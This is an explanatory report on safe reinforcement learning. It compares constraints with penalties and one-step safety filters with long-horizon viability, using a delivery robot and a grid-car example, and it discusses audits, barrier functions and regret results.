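# Single-step and multi-step constraints in safe reinforcement learning, and how well each can be audited

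## What is a safety constraint, and how does it differ from a penalty?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a score after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise its total score. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should do this without, for example, overheating a motor, hitting a pedestrian or draining a battery. Engineers have two main ways to build such a limit into the training problem. They can use a constraint, which is a condition that any acceptable behaviour must meet, or a penalty, which is an amount subtracted from the agent's score when it does the unwanted thing.

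Our example is a delivery robot. Its *state* is its current position, load, battery charge and motor temperature. Its *action* is the speed and steering command for the next second. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state, and an *episode* is one trip out from the depot and back. The *reward* is a number given for delivering parcels on time. The owner also wants to protect the motor, which must never exceed 80°C, and the drivetrain, which should take no more than 10 units of wear per trip. Each of these two concerns needs its own number, called a *cost*, which is kept separate from the reward.

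Most algorithms also *discount* rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full value. They usually discount costs in the same way, so a limit of ten units of discounted wear can allow more than ten units of actual wear, because damage late in the trip counts for much less.

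### The same wish, written twice

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward and a discount factor. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) studies a single controller that minimises one cost while keeping others within bounds. The problems came largely from telecommunications. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks in which a user's session could have a contract that guaranteed limits on delay and lost data for as long as the session lasted. An earlier paper, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996), had already studied how to maximise one discounted reward under inequality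 constraints on several others.

In the notation of Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, the owner's wish about wear looks like this, with $r$ for the reward, $c$ for the wear in one step and $d$ for the limit:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

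The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over all the trips that policy $\pi$ might produce. Written as a penalty, the wish becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The limit $d$ has gone. In its place stands $\lambda$, a rate of exchange between wear and parcels.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Leave discounting aside and suppose that the robot has two routes. The hill route earns 10 and causes 14 units of wear; the river road earns 7 and causes 8. Under the penalty the hill route scores $10 - 14\lambda$ and the river road $7 - 8\lambda$, so the river road wins whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.5. Every weight above 0.5 therefore produces a wear of 8, and every weight below it a wear of 14. The owner who had 10 in mind will not find that number anywhere in the penalty. The constraint, with $d =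 10$, has a different answer: take the hill route on a third of trips, at random, and the river road on the rest. Wear then averages exactly 10 and earnings average 8. (Whether some better-chosen penalty could do the same is a question for later.)

As in this example, the best policy for a finite CMDP may have to choose between actions at random, a result Kushwaha and colleagues attribute to Altman. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, adds that this can be hard to justify in practice, because if chance decides what each customer gets, people will ask who is accountable for the result.

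### Span and strictness

The owner may well object that a third of all trips now cause 14 units of wear. The constraint permits this because it limits only the average. A stricter constraint would be "no trip above 10", which only the river road meets. Both constraints apply to wear over a whole trip, but the stricter one must hold on every trip.

How many steps a constraint covers is a separate matter from whether it is hard or soft, but people often confuse the two. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) divides constraints into cumulative ones, which limit a sum or mean over time, and instantaneous ones, which every chosen action must satisfy. The division is useful, but its standard examples pair long spans with resource budgets and short spans with accidents. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that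 most CMDP methods work on cumulative cost. These methods usually limit its average. Together, the examples and methods make it easy to assume that a limit over many steps must be soft and a limit on each step must be hard.

The span of a constraint doesn't determine how strictly it must hold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common formulations, including a per-step limit that holds only on average and a whole-episode limit that holds without exception. The table sorts the main forms by span and strictness. It also includes two probabilistic forms from Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, and a simple limit on motor torque, an everyday example from Kushwaha and colleagues. In the table, "always" means with probability one.

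| Span | Strictness | Condition | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Always | $\lVert \tau_t \rVert \le \tau_{\max}$ | The commanded torque stays within the motor's rating |
| Every step | On average | $\mathbb{E}[c(s_t,a_t)] \le d_t$ for every $t$ | At each minute of the trip, the temperature averaged over many trips is at most 80°C |
| Every step | With a given probability | $\Pr[c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) > \eta] \le \epsilon$ | At any one moment the chance of exceeding 80°C is at most 1% |
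| Every step | Always | $\Pr[c(s_t,a_t) \le d_t] = 1$ for every $t$ | The motor never exceeds 80°C |
| Whole episode | On average | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)] \le d$ | Wear averages at most 10 units per trip |
| Whole episode | With a given probability | $\Pr[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) > \eta] \le \epsilon$ | At most one trip in 100 causes more than 10 units of wear |
| Whole episode | With a given probability | $\Pr[\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}] \le \delta$ | At most one trip in 100 includes any overheating |
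| Whole episode | Always | $\Pr[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d] = 1$ | No trip causes more than 10 units of wear |

Small differences in wording can move a rule from one row to another, with large effects. Nine trips at 75°C and a tenth at 120°C average 79.5°C, so a robot that burns out its motor on every tenth trip can satisfy the per-step average rule. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes expected-cost CMDPs in general because they can permit rare catastrophes on individual runs. The two 1 percent rules about overheating also differ, since "1 percent" means little without knowing what it is a percentage of. If a trip has 600 steps and the risk at each were independent of the others, a 1 percent chance per step would mean some overheating on more than 99 percent of trips. Real temperatures change gradually, so the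 true figure would be lower.

A specification must also define when the limit starts to apply. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of constraints that must hold at every step, distinguishes methods whose policies are safe only after training converges from methods that keep every intermediate policy safe. The difference matters a good deal if the robot learns on a public pavement, but hardly at all if it learns in a simulator.

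### One-step checks that depend on the far future

The torque rule can be checked from the command alone. "Never above 80°C" is harder to keep because the motor's temperature at any moment depends on earlier actions. Suppose the robot is at the foot of a long ramp with its motor at 70°C, still within the limit. If the ramp is too narrow to turn on and the motor heats even while holding still, the robot can't avoid overheating once it starts to climb. It must therefore be kept from entering the ramp, some minutes before anything overheats.

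A check made at a single step can do this, provided that someone has worked out the future beforehand. Oh and colleagues give a clean definition. Start from the set of failure states. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of non-failure states within which some policy can keep the system for ever; its members are the *viable* states. The safe actions in state $s$ are then those whose every possible next state is viable:

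$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every } s' \text{ possible after } (s,a) \text{ lies in } \Omega^*\}.$$

Applying this rule requires checking only one action and its immediate outcomes, whereas computing $\Omega^*$ requires determining what could happen over an unlimited number of steps.

So there can be two constraints, the one the task imposes and the one the algorithm evaluates. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) base their theory on this distinction in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The task's constraint covers every future step, and the designer cannot change it. The designer does choose the algorithm's constraint, which covers a finite number of steps, possibly just one. A *feasibility function*, in their terminology, combines the endless series of conditions into one. An auditor reading the code will find the algorithm's constraint and must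 then determine how it relates to the task's.

In current systems, the forecast often comes from a neural network. The robot filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) accepts an action only if a learned estimate of future safety, $Q(s,a)$, exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) applies a similar test to language models, allowing only next tokens (fragments of text) that keep the expected safety of the finished answer above a threshold. Both rules fit on one line and their thresholds are easy to read, but nearly everything a reader would want to know is in the learned estimate. A rule's one-step form is therefore weak evidence that it is simple to audit.

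### Three kinds of penalty

"Penalty" can mean at least three different arrangements, and people arguing about whether penalties are opaque tend to misunderstand each other when they have different ones in mind.

The simplest penalty uses a weight set by hand. The designer writes the cost function, picks $\lambda = 0.6$, trains the agent and checks the result. If the wear is too high, the designer picks a larger weight and trains again. In *Position*, a paper in favour of constraints in deep learning generally, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe a task where at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. They needed seven training runs to find a weight that brought the network within one percentage point of the target.

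Alternatively, an algorithm adjusts the weight while the agent trains. The weight then goes by the name of a *multiplier*, and a typical update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

where $J_c$ is the cost that the current policy incurs and $\alpha$ a small step size. If recent trips averaged 14 units of wear against a limit of 10, and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the multiplier rises by 0.2. If wear falls below the limit, the multiplier falls too. Kushwaha and colleagues describe it as the price of violating the constraint. A hand-set weight is the special case in which $\alpha$ is zero, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, so the two arrangements look alike at any given instant.

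*SGPC* (2026) explains that the objective used to train the policy usually contains the multiplier $\lambda$ and the cost, but not the limit. Someone who saw only this objective would mistake it for a hand-set penalty. The difference is that the limit is used to adjust $\lambda$ during training, and nobody chooses its final value. Multipliers tend to oscillate during training, enough that *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a disturbance-rejecting controller from control engineering to reduce the oscillation.

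In the remaining arrangement, an algorithm learns the cost function. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that infer unstated constraints from the behaviour of experts. Suppose skilled operators steer the delivery robot by remote control for a month and always go round the school at closing time, following a rule that nobody wrote down. An algorithm trained on their trips may fit a cost function that is high near the school in the afternoon, or one that is high near any crowd, or one that is high near any yellow sign.

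Multipliers and learned cost functions both count as learned penalties, but they pose different problems for an auditor. With a multiplier, people wrote the cost and the limit, and the algorithm fitted only the weight of the cost relative to the reward. With a learned cost function, the limit may be a definite number, but nobody can readily say what it limits. A learned cost can also appear in a constraint, so whether a rule is a constraint and whether a person wrote it are separate questions. The claim that constraints are easier to inspect than penalties is much more plausible when people wrote the constraint and an algorithm fitted the penalty than when the reverse is true.

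### What an audit has to do

In this report, an audit is a check by someone other than the builder that the specification matches what the owner intended and that the system followed it. It involves three tasks: reading the specification, checking the system's behavior against it, and changing it with predictable effects. The same rule can be easy to audit in one of these ways and hard in another.

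A constraint is easier to read than a penalty weight. A fleet manager can dispute "average wear of at most 10 units per trip", but not "$\lambda = 0.6$". Ramirez and colleagues explain that a constraint level shares the units of the thing it limits, whereas a weight has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward and of any other costs. If the owner doubles every reward, the same 0.6 penalizes wear half as much relative to the reward. This advantage applies to the limit but not to the cost function, and a reader can still misread the limit by taking 10 units as a physical total when the algorithm discounts.

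To audit conduct, an auditor needs records and a standard to compare them with. A hand-set penalty supplies no standard. One can still measure the robot's wear, as Ramirez and colleagues concede, but the penalty sets no limit on it. A constraint does set a standard, and the evidence needed to check it depends on the type of constraint in the table. One reading of 81°C is enough to show that a limit of "never above 80°C" was broken, but a single trip can't show that a limit on an average was broken, and the auditor needs hundreds of trips to say much about a 1 percent limit. Oh and colleagues suggest in passing that their zero-failure formulation supports auditability, but they did not test this with auditors. Ramirez and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it in use.

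The two-route example is most informative about the last task, predicting the effect of a change. Raising the penalty weight from 0.6 to 0.9 changes nothing, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 increases wear from 8 to 14. Moving the limit from 10 to 9 lowers average wear to 9, provided that training finds the best policy. Ramirez and colleagues found a similar pattern when training a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70 percent. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 percent or below, the six largest pushed it to 75 percent or more, and none produced 70 percent. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 of them reached the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked. Their classifier also trains in about five seconds, whereas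 for an agent acting over many steps, the cost of a policy is itself a noisy estimate and multipliers are harder to settle.

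## How is a limit on the next action enforced?

Software can often enforce a limit on the next action without a multiplier, by checking each command before the robot carries it out and blocking or changing any that would break the limit. Engineers call this software a *safety filter*. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 papers whose filters come with hard guarantees and sorts the filters into three designs. *Masking* removes forbidden actions from the policy's options, *replacement* swaps a forbidden action for a fallback, and *projection* changes it to the nearest permitted action.

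Each design depends on a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that returns 1 if a check has verified action $a$ as safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. To build it, the designer needs a model of the robot and its surroundings that covers everything relevant to safety and has known error bounds. Krasowski and colleagues point out that hard guarantees are impossible without such a model.

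### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose the delivery robot chooses among four speeds, and the filter rules out the fastest one near a school. The table uses invented numbers to show how each design changes the probability of each speed.

| Speed | Policy alone | Masking | Replacement by stopping | Replacement at random | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
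| 1 m/s | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2 m/s | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 3 m/s | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking sets the forbidden probabilities to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Here every remaining probability grows by the same factor, 1/0.6, so the policy's relative preferences among the permitted speeds stay the same. For agents that learn a value for each action instead of a probability, the mask must also apply inside the learning update. Otherwise the update could base a state's value on an action that the agent can never take there.

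A mask requires checking every action, so computing time grows with the number of actions, and a continuous command such as a steering angle has no finite list of actions to check. Krasowski and colleagues proposed rescaling for continuous commands. If steering runs from −30 to 30 degrees and only −10 to 10 is safe, the filter divides every command by three. This works only when the permitted range is a box with the same centre as the full range, and it also reduces commands that were already safe.

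Replacement changes only unsafe proposals and requires just one safe alternative. That action can come from a simple failsafe controller that brakes, or from a random draw among the permitted actions. In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues built an early version, which they called a shield, from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements with words such as "never" and "until". Their agent ranked several actions and the shield ran the highest-ranked safe one. The shield works only for small sets of discrete states, because the computation needed to prepare it grows exponentially with the number of states.

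Projection stays closer to what the policy proposed. It solves

$$\min_{\tilde a} \; \text{dist}(a, \tilde a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\tilde a) = 1.$$

Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which exists for speeds but not for a menu such as "deliver, recharge, call for help". It also concentrates probability at the edge of what is permitted (the 0.70 in the table).

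Krasowski and colleagues compared the designs on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All the filtered agents stayed safe, while the unfiltered ones broke the limits even after training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the solver without a solution, and actions on the edge of the permitted set often left few permitted actions at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has a suitable barrier function or predictive controller. Two balancing tasks are weak evidence for a general ranking, however, and the researchers acknowledge that harder benchmarks might change it.

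### Control barrier functions

One common way to obtain the check is to write down a safety margin, $h(s)$, that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The function is a *control barrier function* if the robot can always act so that the margin satisfies a certain inequality. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) gives the discrete-time version, written here with $\kappa$ for the rate:

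$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1.$$

In words, the margin may lose at most a fraction $\kappa$ of its present size in one step. For the motor, let $h = 80 - T$, where $T$ is its temperature in °C. At 70°C the margin is 10, so with $\kappa = 0.2$ the temperature can be at most 72°C after one step, 73.6°C after two and about 74.9°C after three. After $t$ steps the margin is still at least $(1-\kappa)^t$ times its starting value, so the temperature can keep approaching 80°C without passing it.

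With $\kappa = 1$, the condition requires only that the next temperature be no higher than 80°C, so the filter intervenes only when the proposed action would break that limit. Smaller values make it intervene earlier and more gently. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) likewise describes the rate parameter as setting how quickly the filter begins to override the policy near the edge of the safe region. The filter is a projection that picks the action closest to the policy's proposal among those that satisfy the inequality. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, a computer can usually find this closest action efficiently at every step.

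The requirement that the robot "can always act" is hard to meet. The function $80 - T$ fails it on the narrow ramp, where the motor heats up whatever the robot does, so writing the owner's limit into the formula isn't enough to make a valid barrier function. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the main challenge as constructing a barrier function that stays valid with limited motors and brakes, since using one is straightforward. Krasowski and colleagues add that moving obstacles make the construction even harder.

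Designers often settle for a barrier function $h$ that protects a smaller region than necessary. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which develops a filter for AI-assisted motor racing, contrasts this with a hard override, in which a fallback takes over at the boundary. The override can protect the largest possible safe region but intervenes abruptly, while a barrier function makes smoother corrections but generally protects only part of that region. An auditor cannot tell from the limit or the rate whether $h$ is valid or how much of the safe region it leaves out.

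### The safety layer of 2018

Many engineers have no barrier function and no good model, but they do have logs of what happened after each action. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) learned a one-step predictor from such data and added a projection that uses its predictions. Their *safety layer* is now dated, but the whole calculation fits in a few lines, so it is a good example of what a filter does.

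Let $\bar c(s)$ be a measured quantity, such as a temperature, with limit $C$. The layer predicts its next value as

$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

The vector $g(s)$ comes from a small neural network. It gives the sensitivity of the signal to each component of the action. The network can depend on the state in a complicated way, but the prediction is linear in the action, and that is what makes the next step easy. The layer must find the action closest to the proposal $a_0$ whose predicted signal stays within the limit. With one constraint, the answer is

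$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a_0 - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right), \qquad a^* = a_0 - \lambda\, g(s).$$

Suppose the signal is 0.8, the limit is 1.0, the sensitivity is $g = (0.5, 0)$ and the proposed action is (1, 0.2). The predicted signal is $0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3$, which is 0.3 over the limit. Dividing this excess by $g^\top g = 0.25$ gives a multiplier of 1.2. Subtracting $1.2 \times (0.5, 0)$ from the proposed action leaves (0.4, 0.2), which brings the predicted signal down to 1.0. The second component does not change because it has no effect on the signal. This multiplier is related to the one that weights a cost during training, but it applies to a single action and the layer recomputes it at every step.

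With several limits, the layer computes a multiplier for each and corrects only for the largest. The result is exact if at most one limit is active, meaning that at most one holds the action back. If more are active, correcting for one limit can violate another. For example, suppose a second signal is also at 0.8 with a limit of 1.0, and its sensitivity is (−1, 4). Its predicted value is 0.6 for the original proposal, which is within the limit, but 1.2 for the corrected action, which is not. The action (0.4, 0.15) would have satisfied both limits. Dalal and colleagues considered their assumption reasonable for a vehicle among obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is nearest. They suggested merging limits that conflict, for example by tracking the distance to the nearer of two walls.

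The tests of the layer used four simulated tasks. In two, the agent steered a ball to follow a moving target inside a bounded region, in one dimension or three. In the others, it fired a spaceship's thrusters to reach a target in a corridor or a walled arena. Touching a boundary ended the episode. Before training, the predictor was fitted to 1,000 episodes of random actions per task; a network with ten hidden units was enough. With the layer in place, no violations were recorded in any of ten runs on any task. The agent also learned faster, and in the spaceship tasks it was the only one that learned to reach the target reliably.

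Dalal and colleagues compared their method with reward shaping, which penalized the agent for coming within a set margin of a wall. They tried six margins. A significant share of episodes ended in a violation with all of them, and the best margin varied across tasks with no visible pattern. For the spaceship, reward shaping did more harm than good.

This is good evidence for the layer, but the comparison was less even than it looks. The experiments varied the penalty's margin but kept its size fixed. The layer also had 1,000 random episodes that the shaped agents did not. Those episodes could end at a wall, and the count of zero excludes them. The predictor is also a weak point, because training data that lowered its prediction error sometimes made the layer worse, so accuracy alone can't validate it.

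Dalal and colleagues write that the problem may be intractable in general because an action can have effects far into the future. They claim success only for physical systems in which adjusting the action in "a single (or few) time step(s)" is enough to keep the limit. Even in those systems, they had to set the working limit inside the real boundary, by 0.1 for the ball and 0.05 for the spaceship, so that corrections would begin before inertia carried the object across. A heavier ship would presumably need a wider margin, but the formula doesn't specify how wide.

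### Where the filter sits during training

A filter changes what the agent learns as well as what it does. During training, the engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy proposes (1, 0.2), the filter changes this to (0.4, 0.2), and the agent has to learn the filter's effect from its rewards. Alternatively, the engineer can treat the filter as the last layer of the policy, so that the learning algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses the difference between these two approaches.

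Both arrangements suffer from what they call *action aliasing*. In the worked example, the proposals (1, 0.2), (2, 0.2) and (50, 0.2) all come out as (0.4, 0.2), and so they all earn the same reward. If the filter belongs to the environment, an accurate critic (the network that estimates future reward) gives all three the same value. The landscape is flat, and the policy gets no push back towards the safe range. If the filter belongs to the policy, the loss appears in the derivative of the correction:

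$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial a_0} = I - \frac{g\,g^\top}{g^\top g} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero in the top left corner means that a small change in the first component of the proposal has no effect, so training can't improve that component while the limit is active.

Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same under both arrangements if the set of safe actions is convex. For some algorithms, the choice makes no difference. For example, A2C, which samples actions from a learned distribution and estimates only the value of states, makes identical updates in both cases when started from the same point. The two arrangements can differ when the policy is deterministic, as in TD3. There the vanishing derivative is always present, but the flat critic is a problem only to the extent that the critic is accurate, since an imperfect critic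 may still slope in a useful direction.

Experiments by Markgraf and colleagues fit this account. They trained TD3 with the filter as part of the environment and with the filter inside the policy, seven runs each, on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. The two methods performed almost equally on the pendulum. On the other three tasks, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better, because several of the runs with the filter inside the policy never converged. They then added remedies that penalise the distance between the proposed and the executed action. With the better of two such remedies, putting the filter inside the policy matched or beat the penalised version of the other method on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computation. These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method, and on the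 pendulum a large weight could severely worsen performance when the filter was part of the environment.

Krasowski and colleagues also found that a small penalty for triggering the filter improved training, so even systems with an explicit constraint often contain a penalty. A badly chosen penalty weight lowers reward or slows learning, but the filter still determines which actions the robot executes.

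Oh and colleagues proved that training with a perfect filter loses no reward in the long run compared with the best safe policy. Their filter intervenes only when a proposed action could take the system out of the largest set of viable states, so the agent can still take every safe action by proposing it and cannot take any unsafe action. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, every episode starts in a viable state, rewards are bounded and the environment does not change over time.

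Their experiments tested approximations on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive round a circle inside walls. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the car could then reach a known safe state such as a standstill. It allowed no violations in five training runs on either task. A filter that needed less computation, because it relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. Agents trained with either filter ended with at least as much reward as unfiltered ones. The first filter's guarantee depends on a parked car being safe, and a drone in mid-air has no equivalent safe state.

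### A penalty inside the filter

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, took a learned filter to a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Their critic, $Q_h(s,a)$, estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot afterwards does its best to avoid harm. A second network serves as the filter. It turns a proposed action $a_0$ into an executed action $a$, and its training minimises

$$\lVert a - a_0 \rVert^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\; Q_h(s,a) + \delta\big),$$

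where $\delta$ is a safety margin. Dalal and colleagues had tried a similar formula before they settled on the linear layer, but they had to solve it from scratch at every step, which was slow and unstable. Zhang and colleagues train the network to produce the answer in one pass. If no action meets the condition, the formula still has a minimum, and the filter moves towards the action with the least predicted harm.

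In simulation, the robot had to walk at a given speed without any part of its body entering a protected zone. It succeeded in 80.37 percent of 4,096 runs without a filter and in 99.95 percent with the learned filter (about two failures), which kept 97 percent of the unfiltered return. A barrier function based on a simplified model of the robot was equally safe but kept only about 90 percent. When the robot was pushed at the start of each run, the learned filter succeeded in 85.45 percent of runs, against 84.52 percent for the best barrier filter. Its return was about 30 percent lower, because the robot would fall away from the protected zone rather than keep its balance. On a driving task, the average return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when the policy did not train through the filter.

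Zhang and colleagues state that their controller has no formal guarantee, and its safety can depend heavily on the penalty weight $\lambda$. In their test on a simple problem with one moving point, 100 percent of runs were safe at the original maximum weight, 99.99 percent at half that weight, and 0.01 percent at a quarter of it. From outside, the system looks like a filter that enforces a limit on each action, but it enforces that limit through a penalty weight, with the same sudden jump as in the two-route example. A component called a filter therefore may not contain a constraint in the strict sense.

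*CBF-RL* (2025) uses a barrier filter during training to correct the policy's proposed actions, and adds a reward term that encourages safe ones. The trained policy then runs without the filter. This saves computation and may work well, but nothing in the running system tests the next action. An auditor can read the limit in the training code but would have to infer from the robot's behaviour whether it complies.

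### Learning without knowing what is safe

All of these filters rely on a model, a barrier function or a batch of random trials obtained before the policy has to be safe. Theorists have also studied how well an agent can do when it must learn the costs while already under a limit at each step. They measure its *regret*, the total reward it loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best safe policy. If regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as $K$ increases.

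In 2021 Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang gave an algorithm that has regret $\tilde O(\sqrt{d^3H^4K})$ and, with high probability, keeps the limit during learning. Here $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $d$ is the number of features that describe a situation, and $\tilde O$ hides constant and logarithmic factors. The algorithm must be given one safe action for every state at the outset, and it assumes that costs are linear in the features. The agent starts from these actions, estimates which others are safe, and explores cautiously.

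*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) drops the assumption that the agent knows a safe action in advance, and assumes only that one exists in every state. Some violations are then unavoidable, so the theory can only bound their total. The paper uses a strict count, which adds up every excess over the limit. Under a softer count, safe steps can cancel unsafe ones. For example, if the limit is zero and the cost alternates between +1 and −1 for 100 episodes, the soft total is zero even though half the episodes broke the limit, while the strict total is 50.

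Their algorithm picks the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) - Z \max\big(0,\; \hat g(s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat g$ is a deliberately low estimate of the cost above the limit. The weight $Z$ grows with every violation, and its minimum rises as the episodes go by. Early on the agent therefore tries questionable actions and learns quickly which are bad. Regret is of the same order as in the 2021 result, and for linear costs the total violation is at most $\tilde O(H\sqrt{dK})$. A hundred times as many episodes bring about ten times as many violations, so the average per episode falls to a tenth. Wei and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{K}$ growth. That may be acceptable in a simulator. It isn't much comfort on a street with a school. It is also another case of a penalty enforcing a limit on each step. They rejected the ordinary multiplier update because it tracks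 the soft total, in which good steps pay for bad ones.

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, still required safety at every step but allowed for states in which no action is safe. Their agent therefore cannot start with a known safe action for every state. Instead, it starts with a complete safe plan, including every state that the plan might lead to, and knows the cost of one transition at each step of the plan. Its regret is $\tilde O(dH^3\sqrt{dK}/\Delta_c)$, where $\Delta_c$ is a parameter related to safety, and they proved that some dependence on $\Delta_c$ is unavoidable.

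The agent must also know in advance which states could follow each action, though not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues explain why no safe algorithm can achieve low regret without this knowledge. If the agent wrongly believes that an unsafe state might follow the best action, it will never try that action and will lose reward in every episode. If it overlooks an unsafe state that can follow an action it takes, it will eventually enter that state.

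## When is a safe next action not enough?

An action can satisfy every limit at the next step and still make a later violation unavoidable. The delivery robot's first metre up the narrow ramp was such an action. The example of a toy car on a grid shows exactly when this happens and how far ahead a check must extend.

### A car, a wall and a stopping distance

The car drives along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step the controller can change the car's speed by at most 1, and the car then moves as many cells as its new speed. Its top speed is 4 and it can't reverse. It crashes if its new speed is greater than the number of free cells in front of it.

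Suppose the car is travelling at speed 4 with 5 free cells ahead. The controller can hold 4 or slow to 3, and a one-step check accepts both because neither move reaches the wall. Yet a crash is already unavoidable. If the car slows to 3, it has 2 free cells left. It then slows to 2 and uses them up. At the next step it can slow only to 1, and it hits the wall because no free cells remain.

To find a rule that prevents this, add up the ground that the car must cover. A new speed of $v$ takes it $v$ cells at once. The next speed is at least $v-1$, the one after that at least $v-2$, and so on. Even under the hardest braking, the car therefore covers

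$$v + (v-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{v(v+1)}{2}$$

cells before it stops. If $d$ is the free distance before the move, the new speed is acceptable exactly when $v(v+1)/2 \le d$. When the inequality holds, the car can brake at every later step and stop in time. When it fails, no later choice helps, because any other sequence of speeds covers at least as much ground.

An engineer without this formula could search instead. An $H$-step search accepts a new speed if some sequence of $H$ moves starting with that speed avoids the wall. The table gives the smallest free distance at which each search accepts each speed.

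| New speed | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps (same as the formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

Four steps are enough because a car that brakes from speed 4 makes its last move on the fourth step. A three-step search is too short, though its only mistake is accepting speed 4 with 9 free cells, since $4+3+2=9$. A car at speed 3 with 9 free cells is in no danger, but if it accelerates to 4 it will have 5 free cells left, which is the hopeless position described above. With a top speed of 40, the search would need 40 steps, while the formula would still need one comparison.

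The formula is short because it summarises a braking manoeuvre worked out in advance, and it is only as accurate as its assumption about the brakes. If a wet road forced the car to hold each speed for two steps before slowing by another 1, every distance in the last column would double. An auditor who checked the inequality but not the braking figure would miss this.

### The largest set that can be kept

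A state is viable if some sequence of actions from it stays safe forever. The car's state is its free distance $d$ and current speed $v$. Since the car can slow to $v-1$ at the next step, its state is viable when $v(v-1)/2 \le d$. Of the 50 states with a speed from 0 to 4 and a free distance from 0 to 9, ten are not viable, although the car has not hit anything in any of them.

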